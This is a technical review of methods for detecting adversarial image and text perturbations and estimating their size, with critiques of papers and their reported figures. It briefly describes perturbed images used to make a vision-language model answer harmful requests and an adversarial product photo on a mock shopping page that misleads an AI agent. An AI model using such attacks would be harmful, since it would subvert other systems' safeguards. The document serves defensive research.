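$$\log p(f \mid c) = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \text{constant}$$

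This is linear in f, so Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer, the usual last step of a neural classifier. But Ahuja and colleagues point out that a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian features with equal covariances. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and the two clusters in its output layer had visibly different shapes. The argument also does not apply to the inner layers.

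In their experiments, replacing the shared covariance with separate ones improved the AUROC by an average of 1.5 points at the output layer and 9 points at the innermost layer. Mixtures improved it by an average of 2 and 8 points, respectively. Separate covariances at the innermost layer also gave the largest average gain, 12 points in the area under the precision-recall curve, which likewise doesn't depend on a single threshold. These averages combine results for FGSM and for images of unfamiliar kinds, so they do not measure adversarial detection alone.

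The gains against FGSM varied greatly between networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, separate covariances raised the AUROC at the innermost layer from 0.805 to 0.880 in a DenseNet, but only from 0.918 to 0.919 in a ResNet. The mixture reached 0.924 on the ResNet. On the DenseNet it scored the same as the separate Gaussians in all three tests at that layer, probably because the BIC selected one component per class. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving each class its own covariance, and mixtures added little.

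Instead of choosing a density to fit the features, the defender can train the features to fit a density. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* does this with a Gaussian mixture loss. The model has one component per class, with an adjustable mean and a covariance fixed at the identity matrix. For features f from an image of class y, the basic loss is

$$-\log \frac{\mathcal{N}(f;\, \mu_y, I)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(f;\, \mu_k, I)} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|f - \mu_k\|_2^2$$

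The first term rewards correct classification, but by itself it would allow features far from every mean, as long as the correct mean was the closest. The second term prevents this by penalising the average squared distance to all K means. Together they push the class means apart until the penalty outweighs the gain in classification, and the paper shows that the best arrangement places all the means at equal distances from each other. Another version of the loss requires each image to be closer to its own class mean than to any other by a set margin.

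The experiments isolate the effect of the training loss because both networks use the same detector, a kernel density estimate on the features. The AUROCs are for fixed attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, mixture loss | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.993 | 0.749 | 0.984 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.602 | 0.986 | 0.726 | 0.926 |
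| Carlini-Wagner | 0.765 | 0.992 | 0.856 | 0.995 |

On CIFAR-10, the mixture loss raised the AUROC against FGSM by 28 points. Changing the density on the already trained CIFAR-10 networks that Ahuja and colleagues tested raised it by at most 7.5 points, though their detectors started from higher scores. Retraining also lowered the error rate of a 110-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images from 6.4% to 5.0%. However, retraining a large classifier takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible for a defender who cannot change the model.

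The trained features probably still don't match the assumed mixture exactly. With ten classes and the paper's λ of 0.1, its approximate formula for the best arrangement puts the class means about 2.7 apart. At that distance, two Gaussian clusters with variance 1 would overlap enough to misclassify about 9% of inputs, and the error rate would be higher with ten clusters. The networks' lower error rates suggest that the real clusters are tighter than assumed. A kernel density estimate can adapt to tighter clusters, whereas the mixture in the loss has a fixed covariance.

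### Outliers and unstable covariances

Hidden-layer densities also work for text, where an attacker replaces words with others of similar meaning. Such attacks have no ε in the usual sense, but the classifier still turns each text into a vector. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) fits a Gaussian to the vectors of each class, taken from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to classify text.

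The 768-dimensional vectors made the covariance matrices almost singular. Their smallest eigenvalues were around $10^{-12}$, so inverting the matrices greatly magnified small errors. Yoo and colleagues first reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, which can also capture curved patterns in the data. Some clean texts were still far from the rest of their class and distorted the estimated means and covariances. To reduce their influence, Yoo and colleagues looked for the subset of h texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and fitted the Gaussian to it. By default, h is slightly more than half the texts.

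They tested each step separately. The table gives detection rates for attacks on BERT by TextFooler, which substitutes words, at a 10% false-alarm rate. The first column shows results when GPT-2, a language model, is used to measure how improbable the raw text is.

| Texts | Raw text, GPT-2 | Plain Gaussian on features | With dimension reduction | With outlier removal as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
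| IMDB, long film reviews | 48.7% | 86.3% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| AG-News, news items | 75.7% | 77.8% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| SST-2, short film reviews | 31.7% | 33.3% | 61.3% | 66.1% |

Reducing the dimensions accounts for most of the gain. Removing outliers helps on short reviews but makes little difference elsewhere and slightly lowers the result on news. The full method had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model, without training on attacked texts. Short reviews remained hard, perhaps because they give the detector less evidence. The tests left out failed attacks, so they don't measure how often the detector would notice a changed text that the model still classified correctly.

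Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, extend this robust fitting to several classes at once. Lee and colleagues forced every class to share one covariance matrix, whereas separate matrices let each class vary freely but leave less data for each. The new framework lies between the two. It writes the covariance of class k as

$$\Sigma_k = \Theta \odot \Gamma_k$$

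where Θ is common to all classes, $\Gamma_k$ is specific to one class, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Penalties push the off-diagonal entries of both matrices towards zero. One version discards whole outlying inputs. Another discards individual feature values and keeps the rest of the input, which wastes less data when only a few values are wrong.

This compromise matters most when there are many classes with few examples each. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes but only 500 training images in each, so a separate covariance matrix for each class would be singular with more than 500 features. Zhang and colleagues compress the features with a random projection before fitting, and keep every eigenvalue above a fixed minimum. Like the other remedies for singular covariances, this reduces sensitivity somewhat.

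The paper also proves that the estimates can tolerate contaminated training data. If the method keeps three quarters of the examples in each class, the estimated means and covariances stay bounded as long as no more than a quarter of any class is corrupt. This result doesn't guarantee that the detector will notice a small perturbation in a new input.

The framework scores an input by its smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class, which is a weakness when the classes have different covariances. Ahuja and colleagues note that the full log-likelihood is then needed, including a term for the size of each covariance. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 10 in class B. An input that lies 2.5 from the mean of A and 20 from the mean of B is 2.5 standard deviations from A but only 2 from B. The framework therefore gives it the score for B, although the density of A at that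 point is more than three times as high. An attacked input could look normal just because one class is very spread out. The framework trains a final classifier on the scores of clean and attacked examples, which can adjust the threshold but can't recover the information lost by keeping only the smallest distance.

### Combining unlike features

Adding features doesn't necessarily improve detection with a density fitted only to clean data. Suppose an attack moves one feature by three standard deviations and leaves ten others unchanged. The squared Mahalanobis distance rises by an average of 9 whether or not the density includes the other ten. On clean inputs, this distance has a standard deviation of about 1.4 with one feature but about 4.7 with all eleven, assuming independent Gaussian features, so the attack is much harder to detect. A likelihood ratio between densities fitted to clean and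 perturbed inputs would avoid this problem, because the features that the attack doesn't affect would cancel out.

MeetSafe deals with the problem by reducing each image to three numbers before it fits a mixture:

- The first measures local density in the hidden layers. The method takes a random pool of up to 500 hidden units, runs FGSM on training images, and keeps the ten units whose standardised activations change the most.
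- The second, called whitening, measures how strongly the image varies along directions in which clean images vary very little. This makes it sensitive to the same departures from smoothness as a Mahalanobis distance on pixels.
- The third, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's predictions before and after blurring the image and reducing the number of brightness levels. A perturbation that depends on fine detail may stop working after these changes.

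The local density adjusts for parts of the feature space where clean images are naturally sparse. Let $D_k(b)$ be the distance from a training point b to its k-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from a to b, and the local density at a, are

$$r(a,b) = \max\{\|a-b\|,\, D_k(b)\}, \qquad \rho(a) = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} r(a,b)\Big)^{-1}$$

where $N_k(a)$ contains the k nearest training points. The maximum prevents a few extremely close neighbours from making the density look too high. MeetSafe uses k = 8 and averages the density over random subsets of the ten selected units, so that no single unit dominates.

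The method then fits a mixture model, with eight components in the main version, to the three numbers from each clean image. It flags any input whose probability density under the mixture falls below a threshold, which is set so that about 10% of clean inputs are flagged. Fitting the mixture uses no attacked images, but the selection of hidden units depends on FGSM.

The designers measured accuracy over clean and perturbed images together, so guessing would score roughly 0.5. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary 50-layer network, accuracy against FGSM was 0.67. If half the images were clean and the false-alarm rate was exactly 10%, the detector caught only about 44% of the perturbed images. Accuracy rose to 0.83 for the adversarially trained network and 0.93 for the one trained with reverse cross-entropy. These gains came from the classifier's training, since the detector was the same.

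Results varied even more between datasets. With ordinary training, accuracy against FGSM was 0.95 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes, but 0.52 on the larger photographs of STL-10. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy reached 0.96 on the small digits of MNIST but was between 0.50 and 0.57 on both photograph datasets, regardless of how the network was trained.

The designers removed the three features one at a time to find out what each contributes. The table shows how accuracy changed on CIFAR-10 for the network trained with reverse cross-entropy.

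| Feature removed | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local density of hidden units | −0.054 | +0.027 | −0.117 |
| Whitening | −0.191 | −0.234 | −0.145 |
| Feature squeezing | −0.197 | +0.048 | −0.137 |

Whitening was the only feature whose removal worsened detection of all three attacks. The other two features slightly worsened detection of FGSM, presumably because they added variation but little evidence. Hidden-layer density contributed less against Carlini-Wagner than either of the two features taken from elsewhere.

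A single feature sometimes outperforms the whole combination. Against DeepFool on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, feature squeezing alone reached an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for MeetSafe. But squeezing did poorly against FGSM, and whitening did much better. Combining features therefore covers a wider range of attacks but is less accurate against some of them. The number of mixture components involves a similar trade-off. With reverse cross-entropy, accuracy against FGSM fell from 0.97 with four components to 0.90 with sixteen, while accuracy against Carlini-Wagner on the adversarially trained network rose from 0.75 to 0.82.

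### Statistics of the image itself

Added features can come from the image itself instead of the classifier. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 statistics from each image. Nine describe its frequencies, such as how much of its energy lies in fine detail. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions, and two describe edges and texture. The last measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones. It doesn't fit densities, so it gives no likelihood for either group.

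When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9%. Yang and colleagues also trained on one attack and tested on others, including DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images. Here the version based on decision trees averaged 95.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994. The lowest accuracy was 86.2%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC was still 0.992, which means that it ranked the images almost perfectly, but the threshold learned from Carlini-Wagner images didn't suit DAmageNet.

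The paper describes DAmageNet as reserved for testing but uses it for training in some experiments. The main text also omits the perturbation sizes for FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which makes these results hard to compare with those at 8/255.

Yang and colleagues report perturbation sizes for a different kind of attack, in which a perturbed image helps get a model that reads text and images to answer a harmful request. Accuracy rose from 86.8% at 16/255 to 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255, and 98.2% with no limit on the perturbation. The smallest of these limits is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10.

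The most useful statistics were the share of energy at middle frequencies, the irregularity of the frequency spectrum, and the pattern of edge directions. Dropping 14 features that had seemed unimportant lowered performance by about 5%, so together they evidently carried some useful information. Compression, resizing and sharpening also change these statistics, so a detector trained on them might flag harmless processing, or learn a difference in how the two sets of images were prepared.

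The theoretical argument for FeatureLens is weaker than its experiments. One theorem is that if an attack changes two of the statistics, the whole feature vector moves at least as far as those two changes imply, which is true of any vector. Another constructs a plane that separates a clean image from its attacked version. Such a plane exists for any two different points, but a detector needs one boundary that works for all images, and the theorem doesn't establish that such a boundary exists.

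### Which attacks the designers used

These results are hard to rank because the detectors use attack data differently. Some use none before testing, while others are trained on the same attack they are tested on.

| Detector | Use of attacked examples before testing | Fixed attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Weighting the two features | The same attacks |
| Zheng and Hong | None | FGSM, iterated attacks and DeepFool |
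| Gaussian mixture loss | None | FGSM, iterated attacks and Carlini-Wagner |
| Yoo and colleagues | None | Four kinds of word substitution |
| MeetSafe | Selecting hidden units with FGSM | FGSM at the same size, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, among others |
| Yang and colleagues | Training the whole classifier | The same attacks, then different ones |

Zheng and Hong directly compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, testing their mixture against a small detection network that an earlier team had trained on an iterated L∞ attack. They label the scores as AUROCs, but the mixture's scores change with the threshold, so the figures are probably closer to accuracies on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The trained detector scored 98% on the attack it was trained on, 49% on a weaker version of that attack, and 49% on DeepFool. The mixture, with a threshold that kept 95% of clean training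 images, scored 81%, 79% and 88% on the same three attacks.

A detector trained on attacks can therefore do extremely well against a familiar attack and very poorly when only the attack's strength changes. FeatureLens generalised much better, so this failure is not inevitable. Its simpler features may help, but its training and test attacks may also have been closer in size. To find out, Yang and colleagues would need to vary the type of attack and its size separately.

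Several of the strongest results also depend on large perturbations. Ahuja and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.1 (about 26/255) on CIFAR-10, as did the tests of the Gaussian mixture loss. MeetSafe's tests allowed an L2 norm of 5, which for FGSM on a CIFAR-10 image means changing every value by about 23/255. Both exceed 16/255, the size at which Bouniot and colleagues judged that changes to such images become visible, so a careful person might have spotted many of these attacks without a detector.

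## Experiments that recover the size of the perturbation

Most detection experiments only test whether a method detects a perturbation. A few also test whether it can recover the perturbation's size, or enough about the attack to infer the size. The obvious test of the mixture approach would be to fit one mixture to clean images and one to attacked images at each of several values of ε, then check how often the most probable size is the right one. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this or to train a model to output ε directly, though a search can easily miss a paper. The closest density-based experiments use score norms. The others use classifiers, denoisers or simple filters instead of density models.

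### Score norms

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* bases its method, SSNI, on the finding that score norms rise with the PGD budget in a single batch of CIFAR-10 images. The paper does not convert score norms into estimates of ε, so the experiment shows a trend but not how large the estimation error would be for an individual image.

A diffusion model learns a separate density for each level of added noise, and the score norm depends on which one the defender uses. SSNI therefore averages the gradient over a range of low noise levels:

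$$\mathrm{EPS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,\,20)}\, \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

Here $p_t$ is the density of clean images after t steps of added noise. The length of this average then sets the number of noise steps for the image:

$$t(x) = \frac{t^* + b}{1 + \exp\{-(\|\mathrm{EPS}(x)\| - \mu)/\tau\}}$$

The constant t* is the number of steps that an earlier purifier used for every image, which was 100 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The constant μ is the average norm over 5,000 clean images, τ = 20 controls how sharply the number of steps changes with the norm, and b raises the maximum. With b = 0, an image gets 50 steps if its norm equals μ, 88 if its norm is 40 higher, and 12 if it is 40 lower.

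The rule's designers added it to three existing purifiers and tested them on 512 images. The PGD attacks targeted both the purifier and the classifier, with a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and purifier | Clean accuracy, fixed noise | Clean accuracy, SSNI | Accuracy under attack, fixed noise | Accuracy under attack, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.7% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
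| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.5% | 94.1% | 36.7% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, GNS | 90.1% | 93.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.2% | 70.3% | 30.3% | 33.7% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.2% | 75.1% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet, GNS | 70.2% | 72.7% | 42.5% | 43.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SSNI's most consistent gain is that it damages clean images less. Its improvement under attack with DiffPure is about three images out of 512. A simpler rule, in which the number of steps rises linearly with the norm, raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack for all three purifiers, as did using the score norm at a single noise level. All attacked images in a given test had the same perturbation budget. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that score norms help to spare clean images, but little evidence on whether they can tell a small perturbation from a large one.

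In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested SSNI on much larger perturbations. They built mock shopping pages with five product photos and asked an AI agent to choose a product. The attacker could change one photo by up to 64/255, eight times the largest budget in the original experiment. When the perturbation was a smooth, slowly varying pattern, SSNI's noise level for that part of the page rose by only about 1%, from 0.0785 to 0.0793 of the full diffusion process.

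Under a Gaussian density, a shift of size a along an axis with variance v changes the score by a/v. Like the Mahalanobis length, the score norm therefore responds mainly to changes in fine detail, where photographs vary little. A smooth pattern can be very large and still look like ordinary variation in lighting or colour.

The low estimates reduced the agent's accuracy on attacked pages. It chose correctly 56.7% of the time with SSNI, compared with 75.0% with a fixed noise level that gave the same accuracy on clean pages. The gap was almost as large on a second set of pages. SSNI did better than a fixed noise level equal to its own average on the attacked pages, which gave 33.3%, probably because SSNI adds more noise to photos than to the blank parts of a page, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

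SSNI did better against small perturbations. At 8/255 on photographs containing text, it raised the accuracy of answers under attack from 22.8% to 84.7%. The score norm may therefore indicate perturbation size for attacks like PGD that disturb fine detail, but it is not a general measure of size.

### Naming the attack and its settings

*Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (Goebel, Bunk and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network to identify an attack and its settings from a single image. The network had one label for clean images and 12 for attacks, covering six attack settings against each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. FGSM took one step of 1 or 3 levels out of 255, so its step size was also its ε. PGD took 8 or 16 steps of 1 or 3 levels. Goebel and colleagues list no overall budget for PGD, so its settings give only an upper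 bound on the perturbation's size. Eight steps of 1 level can change a value by at most 8 levels, and 16 steps of 3 levels by at most 48.

The network received the raw image, a version filtered to bring out fine detail, or a set of co-occurrence matrices, which count how often each pair of values appears side by side. In a clean photograph, neighbouring values are usually similar, so most counts lie near the matrix's diagonal, but an attack spreads them out.

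Which classifier the attacker targeted doesn't matter for estimating size, so the table adds together the two labels that share an attack and a step size.

| True image | Raw image: labelled clean | Raw image: right attack and step | Co-occurrence: labelled clean | Co-occurrence: right attack and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.4% | – | 94.1% | – |
| FGSM, 1 level, against ResNet50 | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.8% | 98.8% |
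| FGSM, 1 level, against VGG16 | 24.4% | 72.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| FGSM, 3 levels, against ResNet50 | 0.0% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| FGSM, 3 levels, against VGG16 | 0.7% | 85.2% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

With co-occurrence matrices, the network also identified the right PGD settings for more than 99% of PGD images. It was much worse at identifying the target network, and misclassified 75% of the one-level FGSM attacks on VGG16 as attacks on ResNet50. Results were poorer with the filtered images, for which the network misclassified almost 30% of PGD attacks with 16 steps of 3 levels as attacks with 16 steps of 1 level.

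These are impressive results for very small changes, but the network had seen every one of these settings in training. Goebel and colleagues also tested it on settings that they had left out: steps of 2 levels, and PGD with 12 steps. To get a number from the labels, they averaged the settings $P_i$ in the training data, weighted by the network's outputs $y_i$:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i y_i P_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

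If the network gives equal probability to steps of 1 and 3 levels, the estimate is 2. But a network that has learned to separate 1 from 3 may classify a step of 2 as either 1 or 3 with high confidence.

The errors suggest that this happened often. The root-mean-square error was between 0.47 and 0.51 levels for FGSM steps and between 0.54 and 0.68 for PGD steps. If the test used all three step sizes equally often, always answering 2 would give an error of 0.82, and getting 1 and 3 right but always mistaking 2 for one of them would give 0.58. Most of the reported errors were only slightly below 0.58.

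The estimates of the number of PGD steps were even worse, with errors of 3.4 to 4.2 steps, whereas always guessing 12 steps would give an error of about 3.3. Goebel and colleagues also acknowledge that a weighted average can't go beyond the settings in the training data. For an FGSM attack with a step of 10 levels, the estimate would be 3 at most.

### Fingerprints of the perturbation

A classifier that sees only the attacked image has to separate the perturbation from the rest of the picture. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, measured how much this matters. They used 17 labels, of which 16 combined an attack with a value of ε. FGSM, PGD and the gradient-free attack Square each had L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A second version of PGD had L2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The last label was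 for a visible patch, which has no ε.

They trained the same type of network on different inputs. One was the true perturbation, which a real defender would not have. Another was a "fingerprint", an estimate of the perturbation made by compressing the attacked image and subtracting the result from the uncompressed attacked image. The estimate is accurate to the extent that compression removes the perturbation and preserves the rest of the image.

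| Input to the network | Correct attack and ε |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| Fingerprint from JPEG at quality 75 | 85.05% |
| Fingerprint from JPEG at quality 25 | 84.49% |
| Fingerprint from compressed sensing | 55.4% |
| Attacked image | 54.8% |

Compressed sensing reconstructs the picture from a random sample of its pixels. The paper gives its main result as 85.05% in one place and 84.49% in another because the figures come from two different JPEG settings. The figure for attacked images is unreliable because it varied by about 16 points between training runs.

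The paper's statements about ε also seem to conflict. It reports near-perfect prediction of ε but concludes that the approach may struggle to estimate continuous quantities such as ε. The first statement is about true perturbations and the second is about fingerprints. ε is easy to read from a true perturbation. For FGSM, it is normally the largest change to any value. The paper gives no separate accuracy for ε, but a label is correct only if both the attack and its ε are correct. Fingerprints therefore recovered ε for roughly 85% of images or more, with most errors at small values of ε.

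That result depends on widely spaced sizes, each twice the one before. When Nicholson and Emanuele added L2 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, accuracy with fingerprints fell from 85% to 72%. For the L2 attack, the network tended to be right only at the largest budgets. With true perturbations, the network's accuracy was still 97%, so neighbouring sizes can be told apart, but the fingerprint loses most of the difference between them.

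Accuracy is also a crude way to score size estimates, because it counts mistaking 0.3 for 0.4 as the same error as mistaking it for 2. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest training the network to predict ε as a number alongside the name of the attack. A defender could also average the possible sizes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, as with mixture models, though the quality of this estimate depends on the quality of the probabilities.

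None of the 17 labels was for clean images, and the experiment used only successful attacks. The network would therefore assign an attack label to any image, including a clean one. JPEG compression also removes some fine texture from clean photographs, so their fingerprints are not blank.

### Reconstructing the perturbation

A defender can avoid a fixed list of sizes by reconstructing the perturbation and measuring its length. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoising network D to turn attacked ImageNet images back into clean ones. Whatever the network removes is the estimated perturbation:

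$$\hat{\delta} = x' - D(x')$$

The error in this estimate is exactly the distance between the restored image and the clean one. It also limits the error in the estimated L2 size:

$$\big|\, \|\hat{\delta}\|_2 - \|\delta\|_2 \,\big| \;\le\; \|\hat{\delta} - \delta\|_2 = \|x - D(x')\|_2$$

An estimate can thus have nearly the right length even if it gets the pattern wrong.

Gong and colleagues compared three ways to train the denoiser. The first minimised only the average difference from the clean image. The second, Denoised Smoothing, also trained the network so that a classifier would give the restored image its original label. Their own method added the requirement that the classifier make the same mistake on the clean image plus the estimated perturbation as on the attacked image.

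| Training | Average L2 error | Restored image gets the clean image's label | Estimated perturbation causes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the clean image only | 9.3 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Denoised Smoothing | 19.2 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | 13.0 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The estimate closest to the true perturbation was not the one that best reproduced its effect. The first column matters most for estimating size, but its numbers are hard to interpret without the length of the true perturbations. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, FGSM at 8/255 makes a change of length 12.2, so an estimate of zero would have a smaller error than 13.0. At 20/255 the length is 30.4, and an error of 13.0 would be much less serious.

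Gong and colleagues also added between 0% and 100% of each perturbation to the clean image, in steps of 20%, and compared the length of the reconstructed perturbation with the true length. Denoised Smoothing greatly overestimated the true length. Their own method followed it most closely overall, but the simple denoiser did better when less than 40% of the perturbation was present. None of the networks had trained on clean or partly perturbed images, so the results show some ability to handle unfamiliar sizes.

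The results for unfamiliar attacks are harder to judge. Gong and colleagues left AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, out of training. Their method's average error was 8.8 on AutoAttack and 13.0 on the familiar attacks. These errors are absolute lengths, so the error on AutoAttack may be lower because its perturbations were shorter, not because unfamiliar attacks are easier to reconstruct. Dividing each error by the true length of the perturbation would have made the comparison fairer.

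In *Mitigating large adversarial perturbations on X-MAS (X minus Moving Averaged Samples)*, Chun, Hong and colleagues (2019) used a much simpler method. They estimated the perturbation at each point by subtracting the average of a small square of pixels centred on it, such as 3 by 3, from its value. Suppose a patch of clean sky has the value 100 everywhere, and FGSM raises the central pixel and four of its neighbours by 8 levels and lowers the other four by 8. The average is then 100.9 and the central value is 108, so the estimate is 7.1 levels, close to the true 8.

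The estimate is inaccurate where neighbouring pixels differ in the clean image. If a clean patch lies on an edge, with six values of 50 and three of 200, the average is 100. A central value of 50 would then give an estimate of 50 levels, although the patch has no perturbation. Chun and colleagues recognise that the estimate can exceed ε in such areas. When they repeat the correction several times, they use averages of the estimates to limit the effect of these errors.

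The method also misses smooth perturbations. If an attack raises all nine pixels by 8 levels, their average also rises by 8 and the estimate doesn't change. Chun and colleagues consider this very unlikely for FGSM because they treat the changes to neighbouring pixels as independent. But an attacker can deliberately choose a smooth pattern, as Lin and colleagues did. JPEG compression also keeps smooth patterns, so fingerprints would probably miss much of the perturbation.

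### Budgets, norms and ordinary noise

The labels in these experiments usually come from the attack's settings, which specify a budget, the largest change allowed. The actual change can be smaller, so a network that correctly predicts "4/255" has identified only the budget. Testing an estimator of actual size requires subtracting the clean image from each attacked one and computing the norm of the difference.

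The choice of norm can also change which of two perturbations counts as larger. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes an attack that keeps the average change per value within a fixed budget and concentrates the perturbation in the most important parts of the image. The attack's average change was no larger than that of the comparison attacks, but its L∞ size was consistently larger. On ImageNet, increasing the share of the perturbation in the most important tenth of the image from 10% to 24% raised the attack's success rate from 24% to 43%. An estimator that measured only the average change would not have detected the difference.

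The L2 norm has a different problem, because ordinary noise also has a nonzero L2 norm. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a paper on attacking quantum classifiers, sets the attack's L2 budget to the typical L2 norm of natural noise, so a detector that measures only this norm can't distinguish the attack from noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, the common L2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3 pixel levels.

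The length of such noise varies by only about 1% from image to image, so a noticeably longer perturbation would stand out. But this helps only if the defender knows how noisy the images normally are. If someone switches to a grainier camera, every picture will seem to contain a larger perturbation.

Score norms don't solve this problem, because random noise also disturbs fine detail and raises the norm. This does little harm to a purifier such as SSNI, since a noisy photograph may benefit from stronger cleaning. But a defender who used the norm to estimate the size of an attack would raise a false alarm over that photograph.

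## Setting the alarm threshold and testing whole batches

A detector gives each input a score, and the defender has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. The fitted clean density is never exactly right, so the defender can't rely on it to calculate a threshold's false-alarm rate and has to measure the rate on clean inputs that were not used to fit the detector.

### Choosing a threshold from clean data

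The simplest rule is to score n held-out clean inputs and set the threshold so that a share α of them lie above it. With 100 inputs and α = 2%, the threshold is the third-highest score. This rule raises slightly too many alarms. A new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it scores above the threshold with probability 3/101, or almost 3%.

Conformal calibration corrects this by counting the new input as well. If s is the alarm score, the conformal p-value that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study is

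$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and the detector raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. In the example, an input now has to beat the second-highest score, which a clean one does with probability 2/101, just under 2%.

For every α, a new clean input raises an alarm with probability at most α, whatever the score and however badly the densities fit. This guarantee assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the n calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. Song and colleagues' p-value for PixelCNN has the same form but uses the model's own training images, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

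The guarantee covers only false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of phishing classifiers, notes that calibration doesn't improve the ranking of inputs and that the p-value is not the probability of phishing. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of clean inputs look at least as suspicious, but it doesn't account for how common attacks are.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the defender might have drawn, and a particular set can be unlucky. For continuous scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a target of 1%, this gives:

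| Clean calibration inputs | True false-alarm rate for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.54% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.2% |

A defender who wants more certainty can use a stricter threshold. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, choose one whose true false-alarm rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. They allow at most j calibration scores above the threshold, where j is the largest number satisfying

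$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le j\big) \le \delta$$

With 50,000 clean images, α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the plain quantile rule would leave 50 scores above the threshold, while this rule leaves 38. With fewer than 2,995 clean images, no threshold meets the condition. Bates and colleagues instead adjust the p-values so that they are valid at every α simultaneously for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

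Wan and Yang applied their rule to several detectors for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their own detector averages three scores and raises an alarm only if a separate linear classifier also flags the image. It flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images and 99.97% of successful PGD attacks at 3/255. With a threshold set in the same way, feature squeezing caught only 21% of the attacks. These were all fixed attacks, but the results show how many attacks a weak score can miss at a strict false-alarm rate.

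Setting a threshold doesn't require attacked inputs, but many detectors need them for other steps, such as weighting the layers in Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina refitted that detector and another using only clean data. The refitted detectors had AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.79, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for their own method, which checks whether an input's nearest class stays the same under random projections of its activations. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, the low values mean that the refitted detectors' scores were poor. Drenkow and colleagues also gave every method only a small calibration set, so the missing attack data may not explain the whole gap.

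### How many alarms are real

If a share π of inputs are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

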